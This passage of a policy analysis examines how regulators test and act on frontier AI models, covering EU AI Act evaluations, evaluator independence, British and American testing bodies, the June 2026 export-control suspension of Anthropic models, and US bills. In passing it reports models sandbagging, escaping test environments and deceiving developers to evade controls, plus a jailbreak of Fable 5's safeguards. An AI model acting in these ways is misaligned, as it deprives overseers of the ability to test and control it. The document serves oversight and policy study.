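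The Commission can also set a minimum speed. Without one, a provider could technically comply by offering a very slow connection. At one prompt a minute, a test of 100,000 prompts would take ten weeks.

Evaluators' access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. They may need only an API to find out whether a model answers dangerous questions about viruses. To find out whether it is hiding an ability, known as sandbagging, they may have to fine-tune it or examine its internal activity, which requires much deeper access. In his comments on the draft regulation, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute cites METR's report that its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results (Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

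The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions could train its model on them. It could also recognise the Commission's account and give it a more cautious version of the model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test.

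### Who counts as an independent expert

The Commission can find experts through an open call and may keep a list for later cases. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a public procurement procedure.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert.

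Automatically excluding evaluators that recently had contracts with the developer would rule out much of the field. If the Commission wanted to evaluate an OpenAI model next spring, it would have to consider the recent contracts that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have had with the company. A developer that hires many of the good evaluators, even for good reasons, therefore makes them look less independent to the regulator.

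The provider can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert is unsuitable, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This clause cites the wrong paragraph for the provider's right to object, probably because someone renumbered the article late in drafting. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose changed circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence.

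### From the March draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft dated 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The Commission kept the draft's provisions for employee-level access and for switching off logs. It gave providers at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings in a case that may lead to a fine, up from the 14 days that *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from the draft.

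Uuk supported the access powers but considered the independence rules weaker than those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency looks at experts' employment in the drug industry over the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five. The final text meets some of his requests in part:

| What Uuk asked for | What the final regulation contains |
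|---|---|
| Public declarations of interests over three years, including those of close family | A declaration of interest, as for members of the scientific panel |
| A duty to dismiss experts who lose their independence | A power to dismiss them |
| From August 2028, automatic exclusion for a conflict of interest in the past 12 months | A review of contracts over at least 12 months, without automatic exclusion |
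| A 12-month ban on joining a provider after an evaluation | No such ban |
| Published summaries of the findings | No duty to publish |
| Enough time for complex models | No rule on how long an evaluation lasts |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | No explicit mention, but employee-level access could include both |

The missing ban on later employment is a weakness, because an expert could write a lenient report and join the company a month later. Elsewhere, the regulation requires outside lawyers and experts who see confidential files on a provider's behalf to tell the Commission if they join that provider or a competitor within three years. The Commission could have required at least as much of its own evaluators.

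Leniency about past employment is easier to justify. Uuk himself proposed a transitional period, until 2 August 2028, in which people could go straight from working for a developer to working on an evaluation, because so few others have the skills. The Commission's flexible list of factors also allows this move, but sets no end date.

### Has the Commission begun an evaluation?

The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. It still appears to be at the first step, asking for information.

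The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set of questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests.

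On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She also asked which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports.

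On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg also dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been more than one round of questions.

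The Commission can evaluate a model before opening formal proceedings, or open proceedings without an evaluation. Virkkunen has complained that she lacks a full picture, which resembles the "insufficient" information that would justify a compliance evaluation. However, testing the model would answer only some of her questions. Evaluators could find out whether it still tries to break out of a test environment, but they would need the company's records to learn how often this happened in July.

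The companies may also argue that the AI Act does not apply. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies won this argument, the Commission could still evaluate their released models, but would have a much weaker claim to evaluate those they use only in the laboratory.

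### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested models from several leading developers before release, with their agreement. No British law requires developers to give it access, and it cannot block a release.

The institute also develops methods that others can use. Its best-known tool is Inspect, free software for running evaluations. In December 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. Uuk cites that test and METR's work on o3 to support a view widely shared among evaluators, that they can be more thorough when they have access to a model for longer.

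One advantage of a voluntary institute over a regulator is that if its testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem without handing evidence to the body that might fine it. A provider that opens its systems to the AI Office takes that risk, so its lawyers will probably want to review every answer it gives.

The disadvantage is that the company can end the arrangement, give the institute less time, or ignore its findings. The institute's position is that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. This fits its limited role, since it warns developers and the government about dangers but does not approve systems.

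### The American route

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. In August 2024, under its old name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. CAISI tests models and works on standards. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and did not need the company's cooperation because anyone can download those models.

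Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so a developer can decline to take part, or release the model whatever the testers find.

The American order allows access for at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum of 20 working days that the EU Code suggests for most tests. If a company offered only ten calendar days, testers would have about seven working days, hardly enough to set up a difficult laboratory or cyber test, let alone repeat it.

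Companies that sell to the government may not feel free to ignore its opinion, so a voluntary review without published criteria may harm them even though nobody has to pass it. Dean Ball complained that nobody knew how to get approval, which suggests that at least some people in the industry treat the review as a form of permission. If they are right, developers face the uncertainty of a licensing system but have no right to a reasoned decision.

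The next president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. A statute would last longer. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would give the federal government a role in testing, and she would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee when her party takes control of the Senate in January. Her framework is not a bill, however, and the most important question for a statute is whether companies would have to take part. If participation were voluntary, a statute would mainly give the present arrangement a firmer legal basis and perhaps a budget.

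### Which tests the state should run itself

Governments cannot test everything, so they have to choose what to test. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to find out how other industries divide the work. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

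They divide every audit into three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. Stein and colleagues derive a three-step logic from such differences:

1. **Criticality.** How severe and uncertain are the risks, how sensitive is the information, and how costly is it to verify a company's claims? If the answers are "very", the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
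2. **Efficiency.** Who has, or can build, the necessary staff, skills and access? This matters more when criticality is low or there are many audits to do.
3. **Suitable auditors.** Which type of auditor best fits the answers to the first two steps?

Applied to AI, the logic gives different answers for different kinds of test:

| Kind of check | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have mature methods |
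| Most checks of security against theft and intrusion | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have mature methods |
| Standard question sets run through an API | Private evaluators under public oversight | Cheap, largely automated and not very sensitive |
| Attempts to bring out dangerous abilities, with access to the model's internals | Public bodies and experts they appoint | Costly tests, uncertain risks and sensitive results |

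Public oversight in this scheme means that officials accredit auditors, set quality standards and penalise bad work. California's SB 813 is a step toward such oversight. The yearly audit in Illinois belongs in the first row.

For the last row, current practice is close to the reverse of what Stein and colleagues recommend. In the United States, private groups chosen by developers run the deepest outside tests, while federal testers have at most 30 days of voluntary access. The EU's rules, as written, are closer to the recommendation because they let the Commission give its own appointees access to a company's systems.

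The evidence for the scheme is suggestive at best, because Stein and colleagues describe how nine industries are organised but do not measure whether the arrangements work. They assume that a regime is effective if the auditors suit the risk. An industry may have a strong public regulator for other reasons, such as a famous accident.

Aviation also shows that a government's formal role can be weak in practice. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had delegated the work partly because it had too few specialists of its own. A government that takes charge of AI testing without hiring the people to do it could rely on developers in the same way.

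### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. They took the staff who oversee other American industries and scaled the numbers to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

| What the public body oversees | Actual staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
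|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The range is enormous, and "hundreds" depends on a judgement that AI is more like the top of the table than the bottom. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying 40 people by at least 31. Stein and colleagues call this a first, simplistic estimate and accept that revenue may not reflect the need for audits. If an AI company doubled its prices, the method would give a higher number of auditors even though the models were the same.

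A calculation from the work itself may be more useful. Stein and colleagues assume that some tests of a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. The number of staff needed is then:

staff = M × R × T × (m / 12)

M is the number of models tested each year, R the number of risks, T the size of each team and m the length of a test in months. With teams of 12 and the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess, testing one model takes eight person-years, assuming each test lasts two months. An agency that tested five models a year would need 40 people, and one that tested 30 would need 240. So the estimate of hundreds of people is reasonable for a government that wants to test every important release, but too high for one that intervenes only when it sees a problem.

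Current staffing is closer to the lower figure than it first appears. The Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that total includes lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff that year, but many do research and are not assigned to test particular models. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with equipment and overheads, the full amount would pay for 40 people for a year.

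The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But the panel's members are advisers and cannot replace a full-time team.

Evaluations under Article 92 are meant to be exceptional, so the Commission could probably carry out a few each year if enough of its staff have the right skills. Where public bodies inspect complex products themselves, as in aviation and medical devices, 70 to 90 percent of the staff are technical specialists. Governments struggle to hire AI specialists because AI companies pay far more.

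Stein and colleagues suggest using public funds and industry fees to pay for a pool of accredited specialists whom an agency can call on at short notice. The Commission's standing list could serve as such a pool. But it would still draw on the same few people as everyone else, so Uuk also wants the Commission to pay for training and for independent evaluation groups.

The AI Office is considering another way to obtain deep tests without employing all the testers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators. It includes questions about how long the evaluators should stay, what they may publish and whether a regulator should grade them. If the AI Office comes to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art, it could press signatories of the Code to accept it. The evaluators would then need less public money, but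 the companies might still choose who evaluates them.

### Secrecy

Regulation 2026/1755 gives the Commission's experts better access than almost any private evaluator has, but the public may learn less from them. The experts must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish even a summary. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, subject to narrow redactions. Uuk warns that without publication, neither journalists nor the European Parliament can judge how well the Commission enforces the Act.

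Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed report on how testers made a model help with a weapon would be useful to anyone who wanted to do the same, and developers could train later models on published test questions. But these reasons do not apply to a short notice listing the risks the Commission tested a model for, the level of access it had, and the conclusion it reached. The Commission could publish such notices without a new law.

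Developers also object on security grounds. If a company switches off the logs of who has used its model's weights, it loses one way of noticing a theft, and the outside experts become attractive targets for spies. The Commission can reduce these risks by testing on the provider's servers, so that the weights stay there. It must also check the experts' security arrangements before it appoints them.

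### Political pressure

Public evaluators may have to please ministers, much as private evaluators fear losing clients. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. Because the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, it may be tempted to delay or begin an evaluation for reasons unrelated to the model. Member states can lobby through the AI Board, and some have their own AI companies to protect.

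The Commission must state its reasons when it requests access to a model, and the provider can challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. These rules protect companies against unjustified evaluations. They do much less to protect the public if the Commission drops a justified evaluation, because no provider will sue to have its own model tested.

Publishing the experts' main findings would also help protect against political pressure. The Commission could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to explain why. This would be a stronger safeguard than further rules about the experts' past contracts, because the pressure falls mainly on the officials who commission the tests.

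### Dependence on the companies

A legal right of access helps officials only if they know what to ask for. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the Commission, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Even an honest provider would then give the regulator an incomplete answer.

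The same problem affects evaluations. The Commission has to specify in its access decision which components it wants to examine. If a developer has a more capable version that it uses only internally, officials cannot name that version unless they know it exists. They could test the public version thoroughly, find nothing alarming and miss the internal one, which matters most.

The British and American testers are in a weaker position because a company can refuse even a precise request. They can offer expertise, including knowledge of weapons that private evaluators may not lawfully see. Developers have some reason to cooperate while they want that help, but a company that expects a bad result before an important launch has a reason to delay testing.

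The Commission has begun to build sources of information that do not depend on the companies' management. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a whistleblower tool. An engineer who knows about an undisclosed internal model could report it through the whistleblower tool, and the Commission could then ask for that model by name.

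## What regulators can do after a bad result

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model a few weeks before its planned release. Even with its safeguards on, the model guides people with a basic science degree through several difficult steps in making a dangerous virus and gives them details they could not have found elsewhere. The developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it in Europe and the United States.

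Under the EU and state laws now in force, a bad test result is not an offence. The developer breaks the law only through what it does next, such as hiding the result or releasing the model without a safeguard it promised. To stop the release, a regulator must show such a breach or use a power that does not require one.

### From a request to a fine in the EU

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request measures from a provider when they are necessary and appropriate. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

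In the invented case, the developer's own contractor found the problem, so there has been no evaluation under Article 92. Before requesting safeguards, the Commission would have to test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Article 93 does not require this before the Commission requests a withdrawal. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a withdrawal on less evidence than it would need to request safeguards, although a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough.

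A case could proceed as follows:

1. The Commission holds a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action.
2. If the dialogue fails, the Commission requests measures.
3. If the provider does not comply, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. Under the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the provider's reply may be no longer than 50 pages plus annexes.
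4. The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds or misstates information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For the invented developer, the maximum would be $600 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must take account of any commitments the provider made in the dialogue or under the Code of Practice.

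The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A fine may therefore come long after the danger, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the closing decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

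In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens proceedings. In the invented case, the Commission could easily show a risk of serious damage to health, but it would also need a provisional finding that the provider had infringed the Act, which would be harder. If the provider released the model without fixing the weakness, the Commission could argue that it had failed to reduce a systemic risk. The provider could reply that it had applied its own acceptance criteria, as the Code allows, and found the remaining risk acceptable.

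The article sets no maximum duration for an interim measure and does not mention a hearing beforehand. The power to take interim measures may also be open to legal challenge. Article 93 does not list them, so the power comes from an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted to settle procedure. By contrast, legislators wrote the equivalent power into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators never granted. The Commission could answer that it may already request a withdrawal and has only added a faster way to do so. The argument remains theoretical because the Commission has not yet used the power.

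### State penalties and what triggers them

California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer on four grounds. The developer may have failed to publish or send a required document, made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report a critical safety incident, or departed from its own framework. New York and Illinois penalise largely the same failures, and Illinois adds a missed audit. Latham & Watkins compare the amounts and deadlines:

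| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The finding about the virus would not start any of these clocks. In Illinois, a critical safety incident is one of four events:

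- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In the invented case, nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one. The developer would have to summarise the result in its transparency report when it released the model, but could redact the details to protect public safety. If it also used the model internally, the result should appear in its next summary to the state agency. Otherwise, it would not have to tell an official before the release.

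After a bad result, the developer's own framework determines whether it may release the model. The framework might require the developer to withhold the model, or only to monitor customers more closely. None of the three states lets an official stop a release because of a test result, now that New York has dropped its original ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. At $20 billion a year, the developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and the EU's maximum fine in 11 days. An attorney general could try to claim several violations, and a public finding of dishonesty might cost a company more than the penalty. But the penalty alone would not deter a company that expected a month of extra sales from an early release.

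### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

No statute lets federal officials suspend a model because it failed a test. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result through export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

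Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that it cut off everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

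The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, a legal journal, reports that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review identifies Part 744 of the export regulations as its legal basis.

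HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names two more specific grounds. One is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which members of the House also cite in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). That section covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, and the department applied it to every foreign user of a commercial chatbot.

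Lawyers disagreed about whether this use of export law was legal. A foreign customer receives the model's answers, but the model itself stays on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the approach unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

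The letter gave no details, so most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look weak. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass (or "jailbreak") Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of this. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

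If that account is right, the finding did not show that Fable 5 added to the danger from models already on the market. Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. The government may have had better evidence that it did not share. According to S&P Global (2026), an official at the department later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review.

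The department first relaxed the order for Mythos 5 in late June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use it because he considered the safeguards appropriate (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

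In exchange, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how Fable 5 now passes some cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The European Commission could have asked for similar safeguards under Article 93, but only after an evaluation, and the provider could have challenged the decision in court. Anthropic instead negotiated while its best products were offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

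Export controls are also poorly suited to the purpose. The order did not prohibit Americans from using Fable 5, so an American criminal would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. In June, Anthropic was the chokepoint because it ran the models on servers it controlled. The department could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

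The US government also applied less formal pressure by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A developer is likely to take such a request seriously when a competitor has just lost its main product for 18 days.

### The proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this ad hoc approach with a set procedure. Their bills differ mainly in who could hold back a model's release and on what grounds.

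Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model, its safety tests and its deployment plans before releasing or substantially modifying it. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could extend that once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

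The developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk reports that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an endless review, but dangerous models could be released because a busy agency hadn't finished reviewing them. If six developers each submitted one new or modified model a month, the agency would have 72 reviews a year. At 30 days each, about six would be under way at any time, or about 12 with extensions. An agency with enough staff for eight at a time could not extend many reviews without missing deadlines. Developers could add to the backlog by submitting many versions at once.

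Gottheimer says private testers cannot replace the NSA because they lack capacity and security clearances. He is right about the clearances, which matter for testing a model's weapons knowledge, but the NSA would also be short of specialists.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in the programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, just under 2 percent of the invented developer's daily revenue, and the bill sets no maximum.

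The bill sets no pass mark. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and develop recommended containment measures, but a developer that cooperated could release the model regardless of the findings. This is sensible because the bill defines failure broadly. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Every current model does that sometimes, so a rule that blocked release after any such scenario would block them all.

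Hawley and Blumenthal mainly want evidence for a later law. The department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including standards and licensing procedures. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators pressed for a vote in September, but that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against overly burdensome rules.

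Three Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Under the bill, an independent verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary could order the model suspended or restricted, including for use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

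Whether the Secretary could suspend the hypothetical model at once depends on the meaning of "imminent". The *FRONTIER Act* bill (US Congress, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so any such risk that exists today is arguably present. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend the model immediately. A developer would argue that "imminent" must require something more, such as signs that a particular group is planning an attack, which an evaluator could rarely show.

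The verification organization's regular assessments would apply a different test, under which a model is acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The result depends heavily on the estimated benefits. If a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year and the feared epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass under the bill with a risk of up to 1 in 200 each year. Many people would consider that far too high for a man-made epidemic, especially since most victims would not be the developer's customers.

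Under the bill, verification organizations lose their licence if models they verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives them a reason to be strict even if they fear losing a client. But only developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months need such an organization. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that smaller companies need only the compliance audit, so if one of them had the hypothetical model, the Secretary would have to learn of the finding some other way.

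In October Anthropic circulated its own bill among members of Congress. It would also give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damages or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, so help with a nuclear or chemical weapon is not covered.

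Baker Botts notes that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The draft would have made the June order very difficult to justify, because a few minor software flaws would probably not have persuaded a judge that 50 people were in danger. Such a rule benefits Anthropic, but it would also benefit any other developer facing an order based on secret evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

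### The same finding under each text

The table applies the invented finding to each text as if the rules for each state were fully in effect and each bill had become law.

| Text | What must happen next | What officials may do | Can the developer release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The provider reduces the risk, applies its acceptance criteria and gives the AI Office the result | Request safeguards after their own evaluation; request a withdrawal; impose an interim ban if there is an apparent infringement | Yes, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable and the Commission does not intervene |
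| California and New York laws | The developer follows its framework and summarises the result at release | Seek a penalty for a breach or a misleading statement | Yes, if its framework allows it |
| Illinois law | The same, and an auditor later checks compliance | The same | Yes, if its framework allows it |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing | Test the model if the developer offers access | Yes |
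| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Nothing | Require a licence for foreign users | Yes, until officials send a letter |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA reviews the model for 30 to 60 days | Recommend changes | Generally only after making those changes, or if the government misses its deadline |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy tests the model and reports the risks | Recommend containment measures | Yes, if it takes part in the programme |
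| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The verification organization refers the model within 72 hours if it considers the risk imminent | Suspend or restrict the model | Yes, until the Secretary acts |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator reports within 72 hours if it considers the risk imminent | Ask a judge to halt the model | Yes, until the judge acts |

Only the American AI Security Act would hold the model back before anyone had decided it was dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a report must reach the government within three days, but the developer could still release the model while officials considered the report. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to make sure people can switch their systems off. That would make a shutdown order easier to carry out, but a regulator would still need grounds to issue one.

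Finding a problem before release matters most for models that anyone can download. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, an order can stop its use within hours, even after millions of people have signed up. Once the developer has published the weights, a recall leaves every existing copy in circulation. Powers to act after release are therefore of little use against downloadable models, and a legislature worried about them needs a check before release.

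### Automatic bar, discretion or disclosure

A legislature could make the consequence of a failed test automatic, leave it to officials, or require only that the developer publish the result.

Supporters of an automatic bar can point to June 2026. If the law had specified in advance which findings stop a release, Anthropic could have prepared for them and the department could not have acted on a disputed demonstration. An automatic rule also treats companies alike. Because the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, some observers were bound to suspect that politics was a factor, even though OpenAI also received a request.

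The main difficulty is that the test may be wrong. A temporary stop is worth its cost if:

q × L > C

Here q is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, L is the expected harm during the delay if such a model is on the market, and C is the cost of the delay. In the earlier example of an imperfect test, q was 61 percent after a bad result. If a 30-day delay costs $500 million, the stop is justified when L is above about $820 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar epidemic in that month would be enough, because the expected harm would be $1 billion.

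A short automatic stop is therefore defensible when the risk is a biological weapon, even if the test is mediocre. A permanent bar is much harder to defend, because there is still a 39 percent chance that the model is harmless and a month of further testing could settle much of the doubt. For a less severe risk, such as a modest rise in online fraud, even the short stop might do more harm than it prevents.

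An automatic stop after a bad result would also give developers more reason to test weakly, so it should depend on tests by outsiders who gain nothing from a low score.
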